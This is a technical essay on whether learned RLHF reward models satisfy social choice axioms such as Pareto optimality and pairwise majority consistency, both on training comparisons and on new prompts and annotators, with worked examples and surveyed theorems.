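# Do social choice axioms still hold on new prompts and new annotators? Out-of-sample guarantees for learned reward models

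## Reward models as voting rules, and what it means for an axiom to hold

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. Annotators often disagree, yet the reward model has to produce one score per response, which makes it a kind of voting rule. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, supplies properties ("axioms") that a reasonable voting rule should have. A basic one is that if everybody prefers one option to another, the outcome should rank the preferred option higher.

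Researchers have proved theorems about whether reward models satisfy such axioms and have measured how often the models violate them. Most of this work concerns the responses and annotators in the training data, but developers use the models on new prompts and for people who annotated nothing. An axiom can hold on the training comparisons and fail for these new prompts or people, so "hold" needs a precise definition.

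### From comparisons to a score

The standard training method rests on a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, or r(a) for short, where a "candidate" a is a prompt together with a response. The model assumes that an annotator picks a over b with probability

exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

Equal scores mean a coin flip, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign turns this into minimising the Bradley-Terry loss,

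L(r) = sum over comparisons of log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))).

If ten annotators compare a with b and seven choose a, the loss on this pair is 7 log(1 + exp(−g)) + 3 log(1 + exp(g)), where g is the reward gap r(a) − r(b). The loss is smallest at g = ln(7/3), about 0.85. If one of the other three annotators switches to a, the minimizing gap rises to ln 4, about 1.39. The loss depends only on the tally, not on which annotators chose a. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) writes the loss in this form, with one term for each ordered pair of candidates, multiplied by the number of voters with that preference.

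A statistician could say that no vote is taking place here, because there is one correct ranking and the three dissenters made mistakes. Ge and colleagues object that people can disagree about AI behaviour because they hold different values, in which case there is no single truth to estimate. The loss is the same on either reading, so a developer who trains on judgements from people with different values is aggregating their votes, even if unintentionally. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that when the model can give every candidate any score, Bradley-Terry training reproduces the Borda count. With equally many votes on every pair, this ranks candidates by how many pairwise votes they win.

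The mathematics is the same when the voters are written principles rather than people. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats principles as voters, with one voting for the more helpful response and another for the less toxic one.

### Two axioms

Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a news article, and there are three responses. A is two sentences long, B is a full page, and C is the same page with typos. Three of five annotators like brevity and rank them A, B, C. The other two like detail and rank them B, C, A.

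Pareto optimality (PO) requires that if every voter prefers a to b, the reward ranks a above b. All five annotators prefer B to C, so PO requires r(B) > r(C). It places no condition on A, because the annotators disagree about A.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) is more demanding. If the majority preferences on all pairs form one ranking, the reward must reproduce that ranking. Here A beats B by 3 to 2, A beats C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0, so PMC requires the order A, B, C.

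Bradley-Terry training gives a different order. B wins seven pairwise votes, A wins six and C wins two. With C's score fixed at 0, the scores that minimize the loss are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward satisfies PO but fails PMC, because it ranks B first although three of the five people prefer A to B. This result is not obviously bad, since nobody ranks B last and two people rank A last. Hollender and Kraiczy also doubt that PMC is always desirable, because it can make the outcome jump from one camp's preferences to the other's as support crosses 50%, where a compromise might be better.

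PMC imposes no requirement in two cases. One is when the majority preferences form a cycle. If three annotators rank the summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, so no ranking agrees with all three majorities.

The other exception covers rankings that the reward model cannot express. Much of the theory uses linear social choice, which models both the voters and the reward as linear functions of a fixed list of features for each candidate. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a small example with one feature and three candidates at 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only increase or decrease with the feature, so it can produce only two of the six possible rankings. Neither puts the middle candidate first, even if the feature is length and the majority wants the medium-length answer.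 Ge and colleagues waive PMC in such cases. Nasipuri and colleagues keep the requirement, so the same model can pass PMC under one paper's definition and fail it under the other's.

### An election with candidates nobody has seen

These definitions come from elections and fit preference modelling imperfectly. Dai and Fleisig (2024) compare the two problems in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a fixed, finite list of candidates and a fixed set of voters, and the theory often assumes that each voter ranks the whole list. The goal is to choose one or a few winners. In preference modelling, the candidates are all possible prompts and responses, and the annotators see only a sample of them. Each annotator judges only a few pairs, only a few annotators judge each pair, and the annotators may not represent the wider population. The goal is to learn a function that can score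 any prompt and response, including responses that did not exist when the annotators made their judgments.

Dai and Fleisig therefore split the task into generalising preferences to new outputs and deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They argue that RLHF research had worked almost exclusively on generalisation, while classical voting theory has little need for it because all its candidates are on the ballot. Asking whether an axiom holds out of sample involves both problems.

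Their version of unanimity also covers unseen candidates and unseen voters drawn from a population. If every voter in the population prefers a to b by more than some margin, the reward must score a above b by more than that margin. Setting the margin to zero gives PO for the whole population.

Their majority axiom works less well. They describe it as capturing majority preference, but it compares a and b by the average of the voters' score differences. That average can favour b even when most voters prefer a, for example when three prefer a by 0.1 each and two prefer b by 1 each. Annotators who only pick a winner also don't report how strongly they prefer it, so their comparisons don't directly reveal the average. A head count keeps the usual meaning of "majority" and needs only the votes.

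### Three claims that sound alike

"This reward model satisfies Pareto optimality" can mean at least three things.

Saying that an axiom holds can be a claim about the training method. Ge and colleagues define Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) as properties of a rule, meaning a procedure that turns any set of ballots into a ranking. A rule must satisfy the axiom on every possible set of ballots, so a single counterexample shows that it fails. They prove that Bradley-Terry training of linear rewards fails both axioms. This means that some datasets produce violations, but a particular developer's dataset may not be one of them.

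The claim that an axiom holds can also be about one trained model and the data that trained it. Nasipuri and colleagues state the axioms this way, as conditions on a single reward and a single set of ballots, and count the failures. Their real-world data come from panels of five people who each ranked four statements written by a language model for a deliberation topic. They fitted a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss to 500 such panels at a time. On the comparisons used for fitting, the reward reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 22.71% of the majority preferences that were not unanimous. The overall rate was 17.51%, which implies that roughly a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. Some of these reversals may have little to do with voting, because the researchers capped the size of the reward's weights and stopped the optimiser after at most 100 steps. The figures are all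 in-sample, so they do not estimate how the reward would perform on a new topic or with a new panel.

The most important claim for deployment is that, on the prompts and responses it will score in use, a single trained reward model rarely reverses a preference that the population shares.

These claims are only weakly linked. If a training method satisfied PO for every possible dataset, and the optimiser found the minimum, the resulting model would not violate PO on its own training data, but it could still reverse unanimous preferences on new responses. Conversely, a method that violates PO on some contrived dataset can produce a model that almost never violates it in practice. A model can also have a low violation rate in the population while reversing a few unanimous pairs in its own training set.

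### Measuring violations in a population

The population claim needs a definition precise enough to test. Let D be a distribution over triples q = (x, y, y′), each a prompt with two responses, and let V be a distribution over annotators. The population support p(q) is the probability that an annotator drawn from V prefers y to y′. By convention, y is the response with more support, so p(q) is at least one half. For a threshold t above one half, the violation rate of a reward r is

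viol_t(r) = probability, for q drawn from D, that p(q) ≥ t and r(x, y) ≤ r(x, y′).

In words, it is the share of pairs on which at least a fraction t of the population agrees but the reward does not rank their choice higher. A tie in the reward counts as a violation, because both axioms require a strictly higher score.

Setting t = 1 gives the population version of PO, which requires complete agreement. Hollender and Kraiczy note that agreement on a comparison becomes less likely as the number of raters grows. If 95% of a population prefers y, a random panel of 100 people will be unanimous less than 1% of the time, and a single misclick breaks unanimity. A threshold such as 0.9 or 0.95 preserves the axiom's intent and leaves more pairs to test.

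Lowering t never reduces the violation rate, because more pairs qualify. When t is just above one half, every strict majority counts, and a rate of zero may be impossible. In the circular example above, any set of scores contradicts at least one of the three majorities.

The violation rate is a share of all pairs, so it can be low simply because few pairs are near-unanimous. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 100 are unanimous and the other 900 split 60 to 40. A reward that reverses ten of the unanimous pairs has a violation rate of 1% at t = 1, but it gets 10% of the unanimous pairs wrong. Nasipuri and colleagues report the second kind of percentage, which divides by the number of relevant pairs. Both measures are legitimate, but they should not be compared.

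The same example shows why ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) follows a common practice and measures generalisation as the share of unseen preferences that the reward ranks correctly, with half credit for ties. A reward that matched the majority on all 1,000 pairs would agree with a randomly chosen annotator 64% of the time. Reversing its ranking on ten unanimous pairs would lower that to 63%. A developer would probably ignore a one-point drop, even though it comes from ten pairs on which the reward contradicts every annotator.

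### What "out-of-sample" can mean

A test can use new prompts and responses, new annotators, or both.

| | Annotators from the training panel | New annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **Training prompts and responses** | In-sample check: does the reward respect the votes that trained it? | Do other people share the panel's preferences? |
| **New prompts and responses** | Does the reward respect the same panel on responses it has not judged before? | Does the reward respect the wider population on fresh responses? |

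Three of the four cells are out-of-sample, and their results can differ. When new annotators judge the training pairs, the reward's scores stay the same and only the votes change, so a failure means that the original panel did not represent the population. When the original panel judges new responses, the annotators stay the same, so a failure points to how the reward generalizes to text outside its training data. Testing new responses and new annotators together is closest to real use, but a failure there does not show which of the two problems caused it.

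Definitions in the literature differ in what they allow to be new. Hollender and Kraiczy extend PO to every possible direction of difference between two candidates, including directions absent from the data, but they keep the same voters. Dai and Fleisig allow both the candidates and the voters to be new. Under both definitions, a single reversed pair counts as failure, and no finite test can confirm that no such pair exists. A bound on the violation rate is a weaker guarantee, but we can establish one at a stated confidence level by sampling pairs and annotators.

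## What the theorems guarantee on the comparisons already collected

Whether a reward model satisfies the axioms on the comparisons that trained it depends mainly on how freely it can assign scores. Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) if every candidate can have any score, but it can violate PO if the scores have to follow a formula based on the candidates' features. This can happen even with complete rankings from every voter and a perfect optimiser. A model needs such a formula to score a response that nobody has judged.

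### A free score for every candidate

Suppose the reward is simply a list with one number per candidate, and n annotators have each ranked all the candidates. Setting the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to r(a) to zero gives

votes won by a = n × sum over the other candidates c of 1 / (1 + exp(r(c) − r(a))).

The right-hand side is the number of votes that the fitted model predicts for a, so training matches predicted votes to actual votes. Adding n/2 to both sides, as if a had also tied with itself, makes the sum run over all candidates. The sum is then the same increasing function of the score for every candidate, so a candidate with more votes gets a higher score, which gives the Borda ranking that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified.

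To see why PO holds, suppose every annotator ranks a above b. Anyone who ranks b above a third candidate then also ranks a above that candidate, so a wins at least as many votes as b against the other candidates. In the direct comparison between the two, a wins all n votes, so it has a higher vote total than b and therefore a higher score.

Ge and colleagues credit Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020) with proving PO for unrestricted Bradley-Terry rewards. The 2020 paper also showed that pairwise majority consistency (PMC) fails, but its results relied on some pairs being compared more often than others. In the earlier example of three news summaries, PMC fails even though every pair receives five votes.

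The PO guarantee is as strong as one could want for the listed candidates. But a list doesn't include new responses, so a developer can't deploy it as a reward model.

### Scores that depend on features

Ge and colleagues study the simplest reward that can score new responses. In their linear social choice model, the reward is r(c) = θ · x_c, where x_c lists the d features of candidate response c and training chooses the weight vector θ. Each voter ranks the candidates using their own weight vector. The linear reward matches a common design in which a developer freezes a language model's internal representation of the text and trains only a final linear layer.

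The features limit which rankings the reward can produce. The reward puts a above b exactly when θ lies on one side of the plane perpendicular to x_a − x_b. These planes cut the space of weights into regions, each with its own ranking, and Ge and colleagues call these rankings feasible. With two features and ten candidates, at most 90 of the 3,628,800 rankings are feasible.

Their first theorem covers any rule that chooses θ by minimising a convex loss on the reward gaps. The loss must either be strictly convex or never decrease as the reward favours the rejected candidate more strongly, and some reward gap must give a lower loss than a gap of zero. Bradley-Terry, hinge and exponential losses all qualify. For each such loss, there is a set of complete rankings, all from linear voters, on which the linear reward that minimises the loss reverses a unanimous preference and also fails PMC, although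 the majority ranking is feasible.

The original proof contains a wrong number, as Nasipuri and colleagues point out. The proof uses six candidates and two groups of voters, and assigns the first group the weights (1, 1), which put the last two candidates in the wrong order. Replacing these weights with (1, 2/δ), where δ is a small constant from the construction, gives the intended ranking, so the theorem stands. Hollender and Kraiczy repeat the (1, 1) in their summary of the proof, but their own counterexamples don't use it.

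### Why a unanimous preference can lose

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example. For instance, the voter's weights could be (0.5, 1) and the candidates a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter scores them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the ranking is a, c, b. We then fit a linear reward with the Bradley-Terry loss, but require the weight vector to have length 1.

The best weights are about (0.998, 0.055). They score a at 1.00, b at 0 and c at −0.09, so they rank b above c, although the only voter prefers c. A unit vector in the voter's direction would get all three comparisons right. It would lower the loss on the pair b and c from 0.74 to 0.67, but raise the combined loss on the other two pairs from 0.60 to 1.01. Because b and c are close together, no vector of length 1 can separate their scores by much. Candidate a is far from both, in almost the same direction,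 so fitting the two comparisons with a reduces the total loss more.

Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a budget. Long or frequent comparison directions have more influence over how training uses it. Removing the limit solves the problem here, because multiplying the voter's own weights by 100 would give gaps of 50, 45 and 5 and almost no loss on any pair.

Disagreement among voters can impose a similar limit even if the developer doesn't. When two of three people prefer one candidate, the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair is lowest at a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. Enough disputed pairs can therefore determine the weights, leaving no freedom to adjust the gap for the pair on which everyone agrees.

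The following case follows the pattern of Hollender and Kraiczy's four-candidate counterexample. Two voters care only about having more of the first feature, and a third cares only about having more of the second.

| Candidate | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Votes won | Best linear reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Q** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.004 |
| **R** | 1 | −2 | 5 | 0.495 |
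| **S** | 3 | −4 | 6 | 0.877 |

All three voters prefer Q to P, because Q has slightly more of both features. They split 2 to 1 on every other pair. The weights that minimise the loss are about −0.11 and −0.30, so the reward falls as either feature increases and ranks P above Q, although every voter values one of the features and nobody dislikes either.

The five disputed pairs cause this because they pull R's score towards 0.5 and S's towards 0.9, and two target scores are enough to determine two weights. With free scores, the same ballots would put Q well above P, because Q wins five votes and P wins two. The failure can't occur with only three candidates that don't lie on a line, because a linear reward with two features can give them any score differences, just as free scores can.

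### Polynomials and small neural networks

PO and PMC still fail when the reward can be a polynomial of any fixed degree k. Hollender and Kraiczy show this for linear voters and every loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero gap. The failures occur with as few as two features and three voters.

This theorem fixes the polynomial's degree k first, then constructs a dataset on which PO fails, using k(k + 1) + 2 candidates. This is 4 candidates for a linear reward, 8 for a quadratic and 112 for degree ten. A developer whose dataset is already fixed could choose a degree high enough to give every candidate any score, and PO would then hold on those candidates by the Borda argument. That would not guarantee that the polynomial behaves sensibly on other responses.

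Hollender and Kraiczy's result for neural networks is narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. For every width of at least two, they show that PO can be violated under some finite limit on the size of the network's parameters. They don't show this for every limit, and they claim no PMC result here. At width 100, their construction needs about 1.5 million carefully positioned candidates. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it gives little indication of how often an ordinary dataset would lead to a violation. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture of current language models.

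Richer features are another possible remedy. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, split a reward's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is how much worse the reward does than a model that knew the exact probability of each preference. One part comes from features that give different responses the same description, and the other from preferences that no single score can reproduce, such as cycles. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because separating responses that used to be indistinguishable can expose cycles among them.

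In their example, three responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with two thirds of the vote. A one-bit description merges two of the responses, while a two-bit description separates all three and reveals the cycle. The best reward is constant under both descriptions, so adding the second bit moves loss from the first part to the second without changing the total. Dong and colleagues report that in experiments the total is often lowest at an intermediate number of features. Limited data or a restricted scoring function could explain this, because without those limits a model with richer features could always reproduce the reward built on poorer ones, and the best attainable loss could not rise.

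### Using only the majority's choice

Ge and colleagues next count each pair once in the loss, in the direction that the majority prefers, rather than once per voter. This restores PMC for linear rewards. If the majority ranking is feasible, scaling up weights that produce it widens the reward gap on every counted pair, and the total loss approaches its lowest possible value. Any other ranking reverses at least one counted pair, which adds at least ln 2 to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the four-candidate example, this method returns S, R, Q, P, the ranking of the two-person majority.

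PO is harder to recover. Ge and colleagues prove that every linear rule that depends only on majority directions must violate it on some set of ballots. The argument starts from a candidate that no linear reward can put first. In one example, seven candidates are scored on three qualities. Three specialists each score 1 on a different quality and 0 on the others, three more candidates each score −1 on a different quality and 0 on the others, and an all-rounder scores 1/4 on all three. Three voters each care mainly about a different quality, and each ranks the matching specialist first and the all-rounder second. The all-rounder therefore beats every other candidate by majority. But its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three weights, which is always less than the largest absolute value among the weights, and one of the other six candidates receives that absolute value as its reward.

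The proof uses a version with four qualities, nine candidates and five voters. A linear rule has to rank some candidate above the all-rounder. For each candidate this could be, Ge and colleagues construct a set of five ballots on which nobody ranks that candidate first and everyone ranks the all-rounder second, so everyone prefers the all-rounder to that candidate. These sets all have the same majority directions. Since the rule depends only on those directions, its output is the same for all of them, and it violates PO on one of them.

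This doesn't contradict the PMC result. When the majority ranking is feasible, returning it also respects every unanimous preference, because a unanimous vote is also a majority. Violations can arise when the features rule out the majority ranking.

### Leximax Copeland subject to PO

Ge and colleagues satisfy both axioms by adding the unanimous preferences as explicit constraints. They call the rule leximax Copeland subject to PO (LCPO).

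1. Give each candidate a Copeland score, which is the number of other candidates it beats by majority.
2. List every pair on which all the voters agree. The final ranking must respect these pairs.
3. For first place, try the candidates in order of Copeland score. For each one, check whether some weight vector puts it first and respects the listed pairs. Keep the first candidate that passes.
4. Repeat for second place with first place fixed, and continue down the ranking.

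Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. It looks for weights that satisfy r(a) ≥ r(b) + 1 for every pair in which a must come above b. The 1 excludes only ties, because multiplying the weights by a large enough number makes every positive gap at least 1.

The Copeland scores of the all-rounder and the six other candidates run from 6 down to 0. The all-rounder has the highest score but fails the check for first place. The specialist in the first quality is checked next and passes. The all-rounder then passes for second place, and the final ranking is identical to the first voter's. Two of the three voters prefer the all-rounder to the winner, but Ge and colleagues' version of PMC allows this because the majority ranking is not feasible.

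LCPO provably satisfies PO and PMC. It also satisfies majority consistency, which means that a candidate ranked first by most voters comes first in the result. It satisfies winner monotonicity as well, which means that moving the winner up on someone's ballot cannot make it lose. It fails separability, because two groups of voters can each produce the same ranking while their combined ballots produce a different one.

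The proof assumes that every voter is linear, which makes each voter's own ranking feasible. That ranking also respects all the unanimous preferences, so at least one acceptable ranking exists. Without the assumption, there may be none. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that if none exists, LCPO cannot fill even first place, and that testing the assumption requires complete rankings. LCPO itself needs only the unanimous pairs and the majority directions, which Ge and colleagues suggest estimating by sampling. It is slow for large datasets, because checking every remaining candidate for every place takes about two million linear programs for 2,000 candidates.

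Developers normally train reward models by gradient descent on a smooth loss, which LCPO doesn't provide. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design smooth losses meant to imitate Copeland's rule and the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Their "soft Copeland" loss levels off as the reward gap grows, so widening a correct gap soon stops helping. A small penalty on large gaps keeps the solution finite. For a single pair, they prove the loss is lowest when the reward is higher for the response the majority prefers. Their claims cover only the best solution with unlimited data, among the rankings the reward can express.

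Their case for the link to Copeland's rule is less convincing. The limit theorem is about wins under the learned reward, not wins among the voters. If the loss levels off completely and the penalty vanishes, adding the loss over all pairs amounts to counting contradicted votes, which is Kemeny's objective. The difference between the two rules matters because Ge and colleagues show that the Kemeny rule violates PO when the ranking has to come from a linear reward. An and colleagues list linear Kemeny as satisfying PO, along with Bradley-Terry and majority-only rules. That fits the usual versions of these rules, which allow any ranking, but it conflicts with the theorems for linear rewards.

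### Adding a correction to each candidate

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear and allow the reward to depart from linearity instead. Their reward is

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c,

where ε_c is a separate correction, or "slack", for candidate c. With large enough corrections any ranking is possible. They therefore look for the smallest total correction that makes the reward respect the required preferences by at least a small margin. Each weight must lie between −1 and 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights could make the corrections look unnecessary.

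No reward can satisfy every preference in a majority cycle, so the method orders the candidates by how many others beat them, fewest first, and drops each majority preference that runs against this order. It never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then any candidate that beats a also beats b. Since a beats b too, a has fewer defeats and comes earlier. A single linear program, LP2, then finds the weights and corrections. The corrected reward satisfies PO and PMC for any voters and any features.

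A new response has no correction, however, so a deployed model can use only the linear part θ · x. The proof doesn't cover the linear part alone, even for the candidates used to train it. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with four candidates at −3, −2, −1 and 60 on a single feature, and one voter who ranks the candidate at −1 first, then −2, 60 and −3. Minimizing the total correction gives a weight of −0.016, with which the linear part reverses four of the voter's six pairwise preferences. A positive weight would reverse only two.

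LP3 therefore adds a penalty to the program for each pair on which the linear part falls short of the margin. This allows larger corrections to improve the linear part. In the example, LP3 finds a positive weight and reverses two preferences, while the total correction rises from 3.03 to 4.95. Because the penalty depends on the size of each shortfall, LP3 is easy to solve but does not always minimise the number of reversals.

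The tests used the deliberation panels described earlier, from Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine dataset. Each run used 500 questions, with one panel per question and 768 features per statement. All the percentages below exclude the corrections, so they describe the part that a developer could deploy.

| Reward | All required preferences reversed | Unanimous preferences reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
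|---|---|---|---|
| **LP2, linear part** | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| **LP3, linear part** | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |
| **Linear Bradley-Terry** | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |

LP3 reverses about a twelfth as many preferences as Bradley-Terry overall, partly because it penalises almost exactly what the table counts, whereas Bradley-Terry is fitted to match vote shares. The limit on the weights also affects the two methods differently. LP3 needs a margin of only 0.00001, which small weights can often provide, but the Bradley-Terry loss on a unanimous pair keeps falling as the difference in reward grows.

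The appendix varies the number of features by compressing the original 768, and here the advantage on unanimous preferences disappears in many settings.

| Questions | Features | All reversed: LP3 | All reversed: Bradley-Terry | Unanimous reversed: LP3 | Unanimous reversed: Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27.95% | 31.30% | 13.69% | 14.93% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | 5.70% |
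| 500 | 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 500 | 200 | 22.12% | 24.40% | 8.44% | 6.70% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |

LP3 always reverses fewer preferences in total than Bradley-Terry, but with 500 questions and up to 500 features, it reverses more unanimous ones. This is probably because LP3 penalizes a given shortfall equally whether the vote was 5 to 0 or 3 to 2. The Bradley-Terry loss accounts for the margin, so when the scores are equal, it pushes towards the majority's choice five times as strongly on a 5 to 0 pair as on a 3 to 2 pair. A developer who cares most about PO might therefore prefer Bradley-Terry in these settings, or penalize shortfalls on unanimous pairs more heavily in LP3.

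All these figures, including those in the appendix, are in-sample, and with 768 adjustable weights, overfitting may partly explain the low rate. An out-of-sample test would have been easy to add, because each run with 500 questions left 2,210 of the dataset's 2,710 panels unused.

### Which candidates and voters each guarantee covers

| Method | Proven property | Candidates covered | Voters covered |
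|---|---|---|---|
| **Bradley-Terry with free scores** | PO and the Borda ranking | Those on the list, with equally many votes on every pair | Those who ranked the list, whatever their rankings |
| **Majority-direction loss, linear reward** | PMC if the majority ranking is feasible | Those on the list | Those whose votes determine the majorities |
| **LCPO** | PO, PMC if the majority ranking is feasible, majority consistency, winner monotonicity | Those on the list | Those who ranked the list, all assumed linear |
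| **LP2 and LP3 with corrections** | PO and PMC | Those with a fitted correction | Those who supplied the preferences, whatever their rankings |
| **LP2 and LP3, linear part only** | No axiom | None | None |

In every row, "unanimous" means that all voters in the dataset agree. In the Habermas Machine data, it means five people on one panel agree, and a sixth person might not. None of the proofs covers voters outside the dataset.

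These guarantees also don't cover new candidates, even for methods that can score them. LCPO's proof fixes only the order of the listed candidates. Many weight vectors produce that order, and the rule allows any of them, so where an unlisted response ranks can depend on which vector is used. Hollender and Kraiczy prove PO for every pair of feature vectors, but only when voters and rewards are linear and the training comparisons cover all directions evenly and have equal length.

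## How a reward model can pass on observed comparisons and fail on new ones

Ge and colleagues judge a linear rule only by how it ranks the listed candidates, so their axioms do not distinguish between the many weight vectors that produce the same ranking. Even with only two features and three candidates, these vectors can rank new responses very differently.

Suppose the features measure a response's accuracy and clarity. One voter has weights (2, 1), so she cares twice as much about accuracy as about clarity. The other has weights (1, 2).

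| Response | Accuracy, clarity | Voter (2, 1) | Voter (1, 2) | Reward (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **C** | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 | 1.5 |

Both voters rank the responses C, B, A, and so does the reward, so it satisfies Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC) on everything observed. Suppose two new responses are equally accurate but one is a unit clearer, a difference of (0, 1). The voters value that difference at 1 and 2, but the reward scores the clearer response 0.5 lower. In the training data, clarity never changed without accuracy also changing, so a reward could penalise clarity and still get every pair right.

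A linear voter's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between them. Measured from the accuracy axis, the first voter's weights (2, 1) point at 26.6° and the other voter's weights point at 63.4°. Each voter prefers every direction within 90° of her own weights, so both favour the directions from −26.6° to 116.6°, a range of 143.1°. The reward points at −26.6°, so it agrees with them only up to 63.4° and reverses the remaining 53.1°. If new comparisons are equally likely to point in any direction, the reward reverses 37% of the unanimous ones. The two voters agree on 79.5% of all pairs, so the violation rate is 29.5%.

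The weights (1, −0.5) are deliberately bad, and Bradley-Terry training would not produce them. But training on these three responses also fails, though less badly. Without a limit on the weights, the loss keeps falling as they grow, and gradient descent slowly turns them towards the direction that maximises the smallest margin between compared responses. Here that direction is (1, 0), which ignores clarity. Limiting the length of the weight vector helps, but at any length the fitted reward still favours accuracy over clarity by more than two to one, which is more than either voter does.

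| Reward | Where it comes from | Unanimous directions reversed |
|---|---|---|
| **(1, −0.5)** | Picked by hand | 37% |
| **(1, 0)** | Bradley-Terry, unlimited weights | 19% |
| **(0.91, 0.41)** | Bradley-Terry, weights of length 1 | 2% |
| **(1, 1)** | Equal mix of the two voters | 0% |

All four rewards rank the training responses C, B, A.

With more features, passing the in-sample check can be even weaker evidence that a reward model will work on new candidates. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a linear reward can reproduce any ranking if the number of candidates is at most one more than the number of features and the candidates' features are in general position (no accidental alignments). In their simulations with six candidates and five features, neither of their linear programs left a violation at any level of disagreement between voters, even when the votes were random. Random votes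 contain no shared preference to learn, so the perfect in-sample result could not carry over to new candidates. With 768 features, as in their experiments on deliberation panels, the theorem covers up to 769 candidates.

### Axioms over the whole embedding space

Hollender and Kraiczy respond by extending the axioms to every direction. For voters with weights v₁, …, vₙ, a reward with weights θ satisfies PO over the embedding space if, for every direction x,

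v_i · x > 0 for every voter i implies θ · x > 0.

PMC replaces "every voter" with "a strict majority of voters" and requires a training method to output a θ that meets this condition whenever one exists.

PMC applies only when some θ agrees with the majority on every comparison, and for many populations none does. Suppose three voters each care about a different feature. A majority favours any change that improves two features slightly and makes the third much worse. To agree with the majority on all such changes, θ cannot put positive weight on the third feature, and by the same argument it cannot put positive weight on the other two. But then θ cannot favour an improvement in all three, which every voter wants, so no suitable θ exists and PMC requires nothing. PMC does apply when more than half the voters have parameter vectors that point in exactly the same direction.

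PO over the embedding space has a simple characterisation. Provided that at least one direction is unanimous, θ satisfies it exactly when

θ = λ₁v₁ + … + λₙvₙ, with no λ negative and at least one positive.

In words, the reward must be a weighted sum of the voters' rewards, with no negative weights. The equivalence does not appear in Hollender and Kraiczy's paper, although two of their proofs use such sums. It takes only a few lines to derive.

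One half of the claim follows directly. If every voter favours x, then θ · x is positive, because it is a sum of terms λᵢ(vᵢ · x), none of which is negative and at least one of which is positive.

The other half uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. The lemma implies that either θ is a weighted sum of the voters' vectors vᵢ with no negative weights, or some vector z satisfies vᵢ · z ≥ 0 for every voter while θ · z < 0. If such a z existed, adding a small enough positive multiple of a unanimous direction x₀ to it would give a direction that every voter strictly favours but that has negative reward under θ. This would violate PO, so any θ that satisfies PO must be a weighted sum of the voters' vectors with no negative weights. The weights cannot all be zero, because a reward of zero would tie on x₀.

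Applying the equivalence to the example reveals negative weights that the ranking hid. The reward (1, −0.5) equals 5/6 of the accuracy-minded voter's reward minus 2/3 of the clarity-minded voter's, yet it agrees with the clarity-minded voter on every observed pair. The reward (1, 0) also gives her a negative weight, −1/3, and gives the accuracy-minded voter 2/3.

This result is related to John Harsanyi's 1955 aggregation theorem. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites that theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of individual utilities. Harsanyi's Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is. This condition alone allows negative weights, but PO rules them out.

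### When training gets every direction right

Ordinary loss-based training can produce such a sum from some sets of comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy consider an idealised dataset in which the differences between responses cover all directions evenly, every difference has length 1, and every voter judges every direction. They prove that minimising the loss then gives a reward model that satisfies PO over the whole embedding space, provided that at least two voters' preference vectors point in different directions. The loss must be convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss meets these conditions.

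The proof has four steps.

1. Hold the length of θ fixed. Since the comparisons look the same from every angle, one voter's share of the loss depends only on the angle between her weights and θ. The smaller the angle, the lower the loss.
2. A best θ exists. Two voters who point in different directions disagree about some comparisons, so making θ ever longer makes the loss on those comparisons grow without limit.
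3. If a unanimous direction exists, the best θ is not zero, because a small step from zero in that direction lowers every voter's loss.
4. Suppose θ reverses a unanimous direction x. Then some other vector of the same length lies closer in angle to every voter. By step 1 it gives every voter a lower loss, so θ was not the best choice.

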